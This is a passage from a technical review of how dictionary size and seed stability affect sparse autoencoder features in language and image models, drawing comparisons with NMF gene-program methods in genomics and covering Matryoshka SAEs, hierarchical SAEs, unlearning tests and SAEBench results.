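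The filter was about as strict as cNMF's in one respect. In the run for which Gerasimov and colleagues plotted the probabilities, all the selected features had a reappearance probability of at least about 0.3 before tuning, and Kotliar and colleagues also require a program to recur in about 30% of runs. But tuning then moved some features towards less reproducible directions, presumably because this reduced the reconstruction error. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that such directions are useful and not merely random. If every unstable feature were removed from a dictionary, it might therefore acquire new ones as soon as training resumed.

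### How close must a match be?

cNMF requires much closer matches than SAE studies do. For vectors of length 1,

distance² = 2 − 2 × cosine

so cNMF's distance thresholds of 0.03 to 0.10 correspond to cosines between 0.9996 and 0.995, far above the 0.7 used for SAEs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule, which also compares the encoder vectors, but its cosine threshold is still 0.7.

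Part of the gap arises because gene programs share a common component, which raises the cosines between them. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) measured a similar effect in clusters of activations from Pythia-160M. Subtracting the mean activation reduced the average cosine between two cluster centres from 0.36 to 0.002.

If the common component alone gives unrelated vectors a cosine of b, removing it changes a cosine of c to roughly (c − b) / (1 − b). cNMF's 0.995 would fall to 0.7 only if b were about 0.98, which would mean that even unrelated programs were almost identical. cNMF's standard is therefore probably stricter even after this correction.

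Whether 0.7 is strict enough depends partly on whether matched features do the same thing. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature's contribution at one layer, ran the later layers and recorded how the model's output changed. Li then did the same with the matching feature from another seed. A pair passed if

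‖second change − first change‖² / ‖first change‖² ≤ 0.25

where both sums of squares run over many images. Li tested 2,560 pairs in each of three settings. The share that passed was 12% at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. None of the 3,200 control pairs in each setting passed when the second SAE had random decoder vectors.

A close match was necessary in these settings but not sufficient. Every pair that passed had encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but at layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with such cosines failed. The rule that best predicted success on a separate set of pairs required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71.

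Li also compared what the two features add at the layer itself. The relative difference is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the decoder vectors, ρ is the cosine between the features' strengths across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose two features fire in exact proportion, so that ρ = 1. The smallest possible difference is then 1 − c², which is 0.51 for c = 0.7. To bring it down to 0.25, c must be at least 0.87. This simple comparison predicted the result of the full test for about 99% of pairs. Merging features at a cosine of 0.7, as the pooled dictionary does, therefore probably merges some that researchers couldn't substitute for one another.

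The test also gives some evidence about dictionary size. At layer 11 of DINOv2, 70% of pairs passed with 3,072 features and 41% with 6,144. Multiplying these shares by the dictionary sizes gives about 2,100 and 2,500 features. As with stable features, a smaller share passed in the larger dictionary, but the total was slightly higher.

Li then tried to replace a feature with a weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE. In any setting, this worked for at most 11 of the hundreds or thousands of poorly matched pairs. One might expect more successes if unstable features were just different axes for the same subspace. Sharing a subspace may therefore not be enough, because the features also have to fire on the right tokens. These SAEs were unusually dense, with up to 552 active features per token, so the result may not hold for typical language model SAEs.

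### Keeping every run

Instead of filtering, one can keep all the features from several runs. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this with eight SAEs at a time. In what they call naive bagging, the SAEs differ only in their seeds, and the ensemble averages their reconstructions. This is equivalent to joining the eight dictionaries and dividing every strength by eight. In boosting, each new SAE learns to reconstruct what the earlier ones left unexplained. The control was a single SAE with as many features as the whole ensemble:

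| Language model | Measure | Single large SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | Explained variance | 0.946 | 0.895 | 0.961 |
| GELU-1L | Stability | 0.372 | 0.745 | 0.707 |
| Pythia-160M | Explained variance | 0.987 | 0.929 | 0.998 |
| Pythia-160M | Stability | 0.204 | 0.731 | 0.680 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Explained variance | 0.948 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Stability | 0.268 | 0.633 | 0.583 |

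Boosting beat the single large SAE on both measures for every model, which suggests that how features are added matters as well as how many. However, the stability measure favours bagging. It scores each feature by its highest cosine similarity to any feature in four other ensembles, which together contain 32 separately trained SAEs. A feature that appears in only a tenth of runs would usually have a match among them. The large SAE also had an L0 comparable to that of the whole ensemble, so some of its instability may come from its high L0 rather than its size.

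Bagging also keeps several copies of the same feature. Gadgil and colleagues tried to remove gender information from a classifier of professions by switching off the 20 features most closely related to gender. For professors and nurses, bagging scored worst at 0.021, compared with 0.047 for the large SAE and 0.066 for boosting. The researchers suggest this was because other copies of the gender features remained active. The pooled dictionary avoids most of this duplication by merging similar features first.

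### Making the runs agree

Another approach is to restrict what each SAE can learn. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires every decoder vector to be a weighted average of real activations or, in practice, of cluster centres that summarize them. A relaxed version allows small deviations. With a dictionary of 2,000 features for DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between matched features in different runs was 0.927 for the relaxed version and 0.542 for a TopK SAE. Their explained variance was almost the same, at 0.893 and 0.895 respectively. Semi-NMF was about as stable, at 0.925, but explained only 0.674 of the variance.

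Brzozowski and Chung traced this stability to the starting point. Archetypal SAEs begin with the cluster centres as their decoder vectors, so two runs have identical dictionaries before training starts. On Pythia-160M, they gave the archetypal SAEs different random starts and measured the average cosine distance from each feature to its nearest counterpart in the other run. After 50 million tokens, the distance was 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. Ordinary SAEs that started from the cluster centres also agreed more closely across runs than archetypal ones did. The tests covered one layer of one language model and images of rabbits from one image model, with one group of training settings, so archetypal SAEs may still help elsewhere.

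The dispute matters for any consensus method because agreement between runs that start from the same place is weak evidence that the data determine the features. cNMF uses random starts for this reason, and an SAE consensus should too. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried archetypal SAEs on GPT-2 but couldn't get competitive reconstruction. Weighting the reconstruction error towards directions in which activations vary little made features more stable, but it also substantially reduced explained variance.

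### Predicting stability from one run

Lim and colleagues built a classifier that predicts which features are stable from a single training run, without the dozens of SAEs otherwise needed to score the features of one. Its AUROC, the share of pairs of one stable and one unstable feature that it ranks correctly, was 0.869, where guessing gives 0.5. Firing frequency alone gave only 0.610. The best single predictor, at 0.816, was crowding, the average cosine between a feature's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

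Crowded features were more stable than isolated ones, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite. They thought every run would find the same isolated directions but could choose different axes in a crowded region. Matched features also had the most similar activations in the most crowded tenth of the dictionary, where their median correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.87 in the least crowded tenth. This suggests that crowded features don't appear stable just because another run is likely to have some feature nearby.

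Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions represent important concepts, which get many features in every run. The crowding would also be consistent with feature splitting. If every run splits the same common concepts, a filter based on predicted stability would tend to keep the finer versions of those concepts and remove isolated features, some of which may be the only features for a rare concept.

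The classifier also needs care when applied to another model. Used on GPT-2 Small without adjustment, it had an AUROC of 0.414, which is worse than guessing. After Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's range, it reached 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a classifier trained on GPT-2. The rescaling requires no extra runs, but training the original classifier still requires several SAEs.

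### What a filter would lose

A low reappearance probability can mean that the dictionary is too small. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts are less likely to get their own feature. If the same odds apply from one seed to the next, many features for rare concepts will appear in only some runs, even though they are correct when they do. A larger dictionary would probably find them more often. This explanation would fit the lower firing rate of unstable features, but it wouldn't explain why so many of them concern spelling.

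Pooling is a good way to find these rare features. One that appears in 5% of runs has a 40% chance of turning up at least once in ten runs and a 99% chance in 96. Keeping only the 16,384 most recurrent features then discards it. The size limit causes this loss as much as the filter does, since a larger pooled dictionary could keep more of the rare features. But it would also keep more of the word fragments, and we can't tell the two apart by recurrence alone.

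Training ten SAEs with 16,384 features each takes about as much compute as training one with 164,000 on the same number of tokens. The single SAE has room for more rare concepts, while comparing the ten runs shows which features recur. A researcher with limited compute has to decide which matters more.

For most purposes, it would be better to keep unstable features and label each with the probability that it reappears in another run. Readers who need a compact, reproducible dictionary can then filter by that label, and those looking for rare concepts can check the unstable features individually. The label should come with a measure of whether matched features fire on the same tokens, since two features can point in similar directions and still behave differently. If several unstable features appear to share a subspace, reporting the subspace may make more sense than choosing one run's axes.

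## Should one size be chosen at all?

An analyst who keeps the results from several sizes doesn't have to decide which one is right. Some genomics researchers already work this way, and SAE researchers have begun to train several sizes together. The extra work is worthwhile if each size captures something the others miss.

### Different signals at different sizes

Way, Zietz and colleagues (2020), in *Compressing gene expression data using multiple latent space dimensionalities*, tested what an analyst loses by choosing a single K. They compressed three datasets, covering 11,060 adult tumours, 11,688 normal tissue samples and 734 childhood cancers. They used principal component analysis, ICA, NMF and two types of autoencoder, which here are neural networks that reduce each sample to K numbers and rebuild it from them. For each method, they tried 28 values of K from 2 to 200 with five random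 starts, on both real and shuffled data, which gave 4,200 models.

They then trained classifiers on the compressed data. Classifiers that recognised a tumour's type typically improved sharply at small values of K, while those that detected mutations in particular genes needed larger ones. This shows that subtle signals appear at larger K, but not that the obvious ones are lost there, because a classifier can use all the components at once and add several narrow ones back together.

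The results for individual components are better evidence against choosing one K. When K rose from 2 to 3, one type of autoencoder reconstructed blood samples much better because it gained a component for neutrophils and monocytes, two types of white blood cell. Its clearest neutrophil component came at K = 14, while the clearest monocyte component from any method was an NMF program at K = 200. With ICA, the monocyte signal weakened as K grew. The component that best separated men from women in normal tissue was also an NMF program at K = 200, made up mainly of three genes on the Y chromosome.

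Large values of K have an advantage in this comparison. Five NMF runs produce 1,000 components at K = 200 but only 15 at K = 3, so the highest score is more likely to come from K = 200 by chance. This advantage can't explain why the best neutrophil component was found at K = 14, or why many other known sets of genes had their strongest match at a small or intermediate K.

Way and colleagues conclude that no single K is best for finding biological signals, although a small one is often enough for a plot of the main groups. They recommend using components from many values of K. For one dataset, this gave 30,850 components, far more than anyone could examine. A classifier for mutations in the cancer gene TP53, trained on all of them, used only 317, from a range of methods and sizes. It performed about as well as a classifier trained on the original gene measurements, so pooling lost little information.

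### Keeping programs that recur

Gavish, Tyler and colleagues (2023), in *Hallmarks of transcriptional intratumour heterogeneity across a thousand tumours*, used recurrence to decide which programs to keep. They collected single-cell data from 77 studies and analysed the cancer cells in 1,163 samples. For each sample, they ran NMF with K = 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, which gives 39 programs in total. They summarized each program by its 50 highest-weighted genes and kept it only if it met three conditions:

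1. It recurs across K. At least 35 of its 50 genes also appear in a program from the same tumour at another K.
2. It recurs across tumours. At least 10 of its genes appear in a program from another tumour.
3. It isn't redundant. Within each tumour, they start with the program that most resembles those in other tumours, discard any program that shares 10 or more genes with it, and continue down the list.

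A program only has to appear at two or more of the six values of K, according to 3CA's *Methods*, the guide to the team's online cancer atlas.

These overlaps are far above chance, since two random lists of 50 genes drawn from about 7,000 share 0.36 genes on average. But agreement between K = 8 and K = 9 is weak evidence that a program is real, because both runs use the same cells and nearly the same K. The comparison with other tumours is a stronger test.

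About 12% of the programs met all three conditions, leaving 5,547, or nearly five per tumour. Gavish and colleagues grouped similar programs into 67 clusters and removed 26 that probably reflected poor data, mixed-up cells or a single study. The remaining 41 include programs for cell division, stress and lack of oxygen. The team expected to find 29 programs in ovarian, skin and brain cancers, and found 28 of them in separate measurements of where genes are active within those tumours.

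This procedure also lets the level of detail vary from one process to another. Suppose NMF finds one program for cell division at K = 4, and at K = 8 it finds one for copying DNA and another for the division itself. Each narrow program shares 25 genes with the broad one but none with the other narrow one. If the broad program has the closest match in other tumours, the third condition removes both narrow ones. If a narrow program has the closest match, the condition removes the broad one and keeps the other narrow one. The choice for cell division doesn't affect the choice for stress or any other process, as it would if the analyst had to choose a single K. The final list has separate programs for these two stages.

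Other researchers run NMF at many values of K but keep only one. *Fusion-driven oncogenic programs shape the immune landscape in translocation renal cell carcinoma*, a study of a kidney cancer, tries every K from 5 to 25 and selects the largest at which every program has its own group of at least five genes.

### Several dictionaries in one SAE

SAE researchers can train several dictionary sizes inside one SAE. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named their method after Russian nesting dolls. The features have a fixed order, and the first m of them form a prefix, which must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest:

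x̂ₘ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ, for i = 1 to m

The loss adds up the errors for a set M of prefix sizes:

Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², for every m in M

The full loss also includes a small term that discourages dead features. In the main SAE, M contained 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 features contribute to all five reconstructions, so training favours broad, common concepts in these features. The last 34,816 features contribute only to the full reconstruction and can be more specific.

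The earlier example of absorption shows why the prefixes help. Say the shortest prefix contains the "starts with S" feature but not the one for "short". If the degree of absorption is δ, the prefix reconstructs "short" as (1 − δ)u₁ instead of u₁ + u₂, so its squared error is 1 + δ². If "short" makes up a share p of tokens, absorption adds pδ² to the average error and reduces the sparsity penalty by λpδ, ignoring the length of the decoder vectors. The sum is lowest at δ = λ/2, so a small λ leads to only slight absorption, whereas any positive λ favours complete absorption in an ordinary SAE.

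This calculation keeps the direction of the "starts with S" feature fixed. The short prefix could also lower its error by tilting that feature towards "short", which would explain why Matryoshka SAEs have more trouble with merging.

Bussmann and colleagues compared their method with BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, using 65,536 features and an average L0 of 40:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
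| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed to recognise one first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The small loss in reconstruction is expected if absorption and splitting make an ordinary SAE more efficient. In another comparison, with 36,864 features, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors of a BatchTopK SAE but only 42% for a Matryoshka SAE, so the Matryoshka features had less in common. Training with five prefixes took about 50% longer. On models trained to play board games, where researchers know many of the concepts to look for, Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage.

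The total dictionary size also mattered less for Matryoshka SAEs, which improved or stayed level on almost every test as it grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. Other types often became worse. But the researcher still has to choose the prefix sizes. When Bussmann and colleagues used three prefixes, the results fell between those for BatchTopK and five prefixes. Ten prefixes reduced absorption slightly more than five, but did more harm to Gemma's predictions and made the features harder to describe.

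The boundaries between prefixes matter because the loss can't prevent absorption between features that belong to exactly the same prefixes. In the main SAE, for example, features 35,000 and 60,000 belong only to the full dictionary. If one is general and the other specific, no prefix contains the general one without the specific one. Choosing prefix sizes at random during training would sometimes separate them, but random prefixes did about as well as fixed ones overall and slightly worse on two tests.

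Even with this order, nothing in the method guarantees the same useful features across training runs or levels of L0, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

### Building the hierarchy into the dictionary

A Matryoshka SAE puts general features first but doesn't record which specific features belong to which general one. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, train four SAEs together and link their features into trees. The SAEs have 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 features. Each feature can have one parent in the next smaller SAE, and an extra term in the loss encourages a parent's contribution to equal the sum of its children's:

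‖f(x)v − Σⱼ fⱼ(x)vⱼ‖²

Here f(x)v is the parent's contribution to the reconstruction, and the sum runs over its children. During training, the method randomly replaces some parents with their children so that the two become interchangeable. It reassigns each feature to the most similar parent every 5,000 steps. The 20% of features with the weakest matches have no parent, because some concepts may not belong in a hierarchy.

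In one tree from Gemma 2 2B, a feature for science, technology and research has a child for scientific disciplines. That child has two children of its own, one for words such as "science" and "scientists" and one for names such as "biology" and "physics". Luo and colleagues report that these parent-child links were more meaningful than links made afterwards between separately trained SAEs, and that reconstruction was as good as with ordinary SAEs.

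The four sizes are still a choice, and they constrain the trees. Each level has twice as many features as the one before, and 80% of them have a parent, so the average parent has 1.6 children regardless of the concepts. Each feature can also have only one parent, so a "blue square" feature must go under either "blue" or "square", although it belongs equally to both.

Other designs relax some of these constraints. *Tree SAE* (2026) lets a feature's parent come from any earlier level and lets features move around the tree during training. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses a small SAE for general concepts and attaches a separate small SAE to each of its features for the details.

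It is still unclear how well such methods recover real hierarchies. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) found that the features of image SAEs generally provide a basis for sensible hierarchies, but that current methods have trouble building good ones. They also note that researchers have relied mostly on selected examples and haven't agreed on what criteria a good hierarchy must meet.

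### A test of recurrence across sizes

Another approach is to train SAEs of different sizes separately and look for features that recur, as Gavish and colleagues did with gene programs. Bussmann and colleagues did part of this when they trained SAEs with 30 to 10,000 features on a small language model trained on children's stories and linked similar features across sizes. In the SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "girl" and female names. In the SAE with 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature.

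Their similarity score compares two features only on tokens where the larger SAE's feature fires. This helps find narrower versions of a feature, since a "Lily" feature can score highly against the feature for female words, but it also means the score can't distinguish a feature that stays the same from one that splits. Testing whether a feature recurs also requires counting the tokens where only the smaller SAE's feature fires.

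One proposal, with sizes invented for illustration, is to train SAEs with 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 features on the same activations. The overlap between two features from different SAEs would be the number of tokens on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one fires. We could borrow the overlap threshold from Gavish and colleagues. Two lists of 50 genes that share 35 contain 65 different genes, which gives a threshold of 35/65, or about 0.54.

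Suppose three features in the smallest SAE each fire on 1,000 tokens. To keep the arithmetic simple, the related features in the larger SAEs fire only on some of the same tokens:

| Feature in the SAE with 4,000 features | Best single match among 16,000 | Best single match among 64,000 | All related features among 64,000, taken together |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No longer" and similar negations | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
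| Colour words | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Words starting with S | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The negation feature recurs at every dictionary size, so the choice of size hardly affects it. The colour feature has no single match at either larger size. It splits into four features and then into twelve, which together cover nearly all of the same tokens. The choice of size therefore determines how finely the dictionary divides colours.

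The "starts with S" feature gradually loses words to absorption. It would still pass if it needed only one match at another size, as gene programs do. Comparing only neighbouring sizes would also miss this loss, because the feature keeps 500 of its 850 tokens in the last step, which scores 0.59. Comparing the smallest and largest SAEs directly gives 0.50, just below the threshold.

The last column is easy to overinterpret, because a large enough collection of narrow features can cover almost any set of tokens. For example, features for individual words could reproduce "words starting with S" even if the language model had no such concept. The test therefore shows how features change with size, but we would need other evidence that the model uses the broad concept.

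Features that combine concepts can also recur across dictionary sizes. A "blue square" feature that first appears in an SAE with 16,000 features may well appear again in one with 64,000. We could detect such a feature by checking whether it fires mainly where two features from an SAE smaller than both fire together. A feature for a concept that the smallest SAE lacked should have no such pair.

Several seeds are necessary at each size. The average match rate in Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment was about 75%. At that rate, assuming independent matches, a typical feature would appear at both other sizes only about 56% of the time, even if changing the size made no difference. Training three seeds at each of the three sizes would take about four times as much compute as training the largest SAE once, if all nine SAEs train on the same number of tokens. This is feasible for small SAEs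 but takes a lot of compute for the largest ones.

SAEs have no exact counterpart to the comparison across tumours. The closest would be to compare SAEs trained on activations from different collections of text, since a feature that depended on one collection would be less likely to recur in another.

### If the unit isn't a single feature

A feature that recurs at every dictionary size may still not be canonical in Leask and colleagues' sense, because it could be a combination of other features, as their meta-SAE suggested for the Albert Einstein feature. But their conclusion that dictionary size is subjective applies to the dictionary as a whole. Recurrence could show that the choice of size matters a lot for some features and very little for others. If hardly any features recurred, their view would look much stronger.

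For a curved concept, a block of directions or a surface may be a better unit than a single direction. Suppose one SAE covers a circle with four evenly spaced features and a larger one covers it with eight. Every direction in the smaller SAE is within 22.5° of one in the larger, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.92, and a comparison of decoder vectors would count all four as recurring. But if each point on the circle is a mix of its two nearest features, each of the four fires over half the circle and each of the eight over a quarter. A feature from the smaller SAE and one from the larger then score at most 0.5 on the test above, so they don't match.

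The circle lies in the same plane in both SAEs. Comparing planes or blocks would show that the concept recurs even though its features don't. It would also remove part of the choice of dictionary size, because the researcher wouldn't have to decide how finely to divide the circle. They would still have to choose the number of blocks and, as Fel and colleagues did, the size of each block.

### Using the network's own neurons

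A more radical answer is to stop training dictionaries and study neurons instead. Cammarata argues that most neurons are understandable once we look closely at how they grow and connect. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. In an early audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. He warns that these percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

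Neurons can look more confusing than they are if we consider only what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that fires on text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and on text about the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to produce "John".

The architecture fixes the number of neurons, but their level of detail still depends on the size someone chose for the network. Cammarata trained versions of an image network that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. In a small version, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. This resembles feature splitting, except that the network's engineers choose the size. The neurons' level of detail is at least a property of the network itself, unlike that of an SAE's features.

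The analyst must also decide how many neurons to consider on each token, a choice similar to setting L0. Tigges and colleagues studied a model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by a pseudonymous group, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed on each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has so many more neurons. These totals cover every layer, so we can't compare them directly with the L0 of an SAE trained on one layer. They do show that a full account of even one token can involve far more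 neurons than a person could read.

For some tasks, a few well-chosen neurons may be enough. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons can steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but are usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

Facts are harder to study this way. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent related concepts. To describe briefly how the model recalls the fact, a researcher will probably have to group those neurons and choose how many groups to use.

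## Does the best size depend on what the features are for?

Kotliar and colleagues write that K must ultimately reflect the level of detail the analyst wants. They chose their own K by comparing how interpretable the programs were at several values. Biologists can make this choice less subjective by comparing programs with evidence from outside the factorization, and SAE researchers can similarly test features on tasks.

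### Known genes, new cells and experiments

The usual outside evidence is a catalogue, such as the Gene Ontology, that lists the set of genes involved in each process. Biologists use a gene-set enrichment test to check whether a program contains more genes from one of these sets than chance would explain. Suppose an experiment measures 10,000 genes, and 100 of them belong to a set for muscle contraction. A random list of 50 genes would contain 0.5 genes from that set on average, and only about one list in 7,500 would contain five or more. Biologists who test thousands of sets will still see a few matches this good by chance, so they need a stricter threshold.

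Kotliar and colleagues rank all genes by how strongly each is associated with a program, then test whether the genes in a given set rank higher than the rest. In the brain organoids, three programs were strongly enriched for muscle contraction genes (p < 10⁻¹⁰), and no other program was (p > 0.19). This suggests that all three concern muscle, but not that there should be three. Kotliar and colleagues had to look at individual genes to identify the programs as immature, fast-twitch and slow-twitch muscle.

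Gene sets were more helpful with two programs for cell division. One was far more enriched for DNA replication (p = 3×10⁻⁵² against 2×10⁻³), and the other was more enriched for the division of the nucleus (4×10⁻⁶¹ against 2×10⁻⁴⁶). An analyst choosing between neighbouring values of K could therefore accept a split only if the new programs match different gene sets. This rule would work only for processes that the catalogue lists separately.

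Another check is to look for the same programs in a second dataset. Kotliar and colleagues found 20 programs in 15,011 neurons from the visual cortex of mice, then ran cNMF on 1,573 neurons from another study. In the second dataset, they found a matching program for every cell type but one and for two of the activity programs, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.36 for those two.

Experiments can provide stronger evidence. The mice in the first dataset had lived in the dark until researchers exposed them to light for zero, one or four hours. cNMF did not use the exposure times, but three of its programs varied with them. One rose after an hour and two rose after four. *Perturb-seq* experiments go further by reducing the activity of one gene at a time. *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits* applies cNMF to such data to study which genes regulate a program.

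### Choosing K with gene sets

Biologists often use gene sets to interpret programs after they have chosen K. For example, *Integrated single-cell analysis characterizes malignant epithelial programs and context-dependent immune associations*, a study of colorectal cancer, selected K = 8 by stability and error, then compared the eight programs with predefined signatures. *Single-cell lineage tracing in tumor organoids identifies expansion states*, a study of lung cancer, considered interpretability when choosing K, but the value it selected, K = 5, also had the highest silhouette score.

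Tan, Doing and colleagues (2017) relied more on known pathways in *Unsupervised Extraction of Stable Expression Signatures from Public Compendia*. They trained ensembles of neural networks on public data from the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, aiming for features that covered known pathways widely and precisely. According to *PathCORE-T*, which reuses their networks, they compared several sizes and found 300 features appropriate. From the features, they also inferred a new relationship in how the bacterium activates the regulator PhoB, and confirmed it with genetic experiments.

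*ADAGE signature analysis* used pathway coverage to study another setting of these networks, the amount of noise added to the data during training. More noise, up to about 25%, increased both the number of different pathways that a network captured and the number of features that matched the same pathway. Counting each pathway once is therefore safer than counting enriched features, because the feature count would also rise if one feature split into several for the same pathway. Likewise, a rising number of interpretable features in an SAE may only mean that old ones have split.

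A catalogue of gene sets can determine the number of features. *A variational autoencoder trained with priors from canonical pathways* describes a network with one internal variable for each gene set, which gave 50 variables with one catalogue and 149 with another. Both versions classified samples about equally well, though the number of variables might matter more to someone studying a particular pathway.

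### Removing facts about invented authors

The most direct test of dictionary size on a practical task comes from Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*. They tried to make language models forget some facts while keeping others, a task called unlearning. They used TOFU, a collection of questions and answers about fictional authors, so the models could have learned the facts only from the team's training.

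Hatua and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000 to 64,000 features on the layers of four models. To remove one author, they compared each feature's average strength on text about that author with its average on text about authors they wanted to keep. They selected the 50 to 500 features with the largest difference and weakened them while the model ran. The feature with the largest difference kept about 2% of its strength, and the selected feature with the smallest difference kept all of it.

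They measured success by selectivity, the increase in the model's prediction loss on the forgotten author divided by the increase on the others. A selectivity of 3 means that the loss rose three times as much on the forgotten author. These are the averages over all layers:

| Features | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
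| 8,000 | 2.27 | 2.60 | 1.10 | 3.57 |
| 16,000 | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 32,000 | 2.06 | 2.92 | 5.18 | 4.63 |
| 64,000 | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

By this measure, the smallest dictionary was best for GPT-2 Small and the largest was best for the other three models. Selectivity differs only slightly across sizes in GPT-2 Small but rises fivefold in GPT-2 Large, mostly between 8,000 and 16,000 features.

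Hatua and colleagues suggest that larger dictionaries help when they separate the features for the forgotten author from the features for the others. They measured this by overlap, the number of features active on both kinds of text divided by the number active on at least one. The table gives the overlap among all the features in use, and the increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Each cell compares the smallest dictionary with the largest:

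| Model | Overlap | Perplexity increase, forgotten author | Perplexity increase, other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.96 → 0.96 | 94.3 → 18.3 | 42.1 → 10.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.90 → 0.81 | 17.5 → 3.4 | 7.0 → 1.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.90 → 0.80 | 20.6 → 108.7 | 12.7 → 21.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.94 → 0.33 | 8.2 → 132.7 | 3.0 → 23.8 |

Overlap falls in the three models where selectivity rises, as the explanation predicts. But the drop in GPT-2 Large, from 0.89 to 0.87 between 8,000 and 16,000 features, is too small to account for the jump in selectivity there. When Hatua and colleagues counted only the 2,048 features with the largest differences, overlap in Llama rose from 0.91 to 0.95 between 4,000 and 16,000 features, even though selectivity also rose.

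In Llama, the largest dictionary was the most selective, but judging by the perplexities, it also did about eight times as much damage to the facts that the model was supposed to keep. The same procedure had a much stronger effect with that dictionary. A fairer comparison would adjust the suppression until every dictionary did equal damage to the model's knowledge of the other authors, then measure which one removed the most knowledge of the forgotten author.

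In GPT-2 Medium, the benefit of a larger dictionary depends on how it is calculated. The first table shows the average of the ratios from many tests, and a few tests with very little damage to the other authors can raise that average a lot. In the second table, the ratio of the perplexity increases is 2.5 for the smallest dictionary and 2.4 for the largest.

Hatua and colleagues meant to keep the sparsity settings the same at every size, but in their training details for GPT-2, the penalty coefficient shrinks as the dictionary grows and is 16 times smaller at 64,000 features than at 4,000. For Llama, the coefficient was constant, but it multiplied the average feature strength. If that average is taken over features, the penalty on each feature also fell as the dictionary grew. The larger dictionaries may have behaved differently partly because they were less sparse, but the paper doesn't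 report L0, so readers can't check.

All the SAEs were ReLU SAEs trained only on TOFU text about authors to be kept. They could not have learned features from text about authors to be forgotten, so the test differs from most uses of an SAE. The result also comes from one benchmark and models with at most about a billion parameters.

### Standard tests at different sizes

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared sizes on a wider range of tasks. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types, with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features, on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. On Gemma, the scores changed in different directions as the dictionaries grew:

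| Test | Effect of a larger dictionary |
|---|---|
| Preserving the model's predictions | Better |
| Predicting where a feature fires from its description | Better |
| Recognising a labelled concept from one feature | Little difference |
| Avoiding absorption | Worse, but only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs |
| Removing a misleading association by switching off 20 features | Worse for most types; generally better for Matryoshka SAEs |

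In the last test, which Gadgil and colleagues used, a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses. The score measures how much its accuracy improves when the researchers switch off the gender features. If accuracy rises from 60% to 74%, and a classifier trained without the bias would reach 95%, the score is (74 − 60) / (95 − 60), or 0.4.

Splitting would explain why larger dictionaries do worse. If gender has 10 features in a small dictionary and 60 in a large one, switching off 20 features removes all of them from the small dictionary but only a third from the large one. Karvonen and colleagues tried switching off from 5 to 500 features, and most types still did worse with the larger dictionary, so the limit of 20 isn't the only cause.

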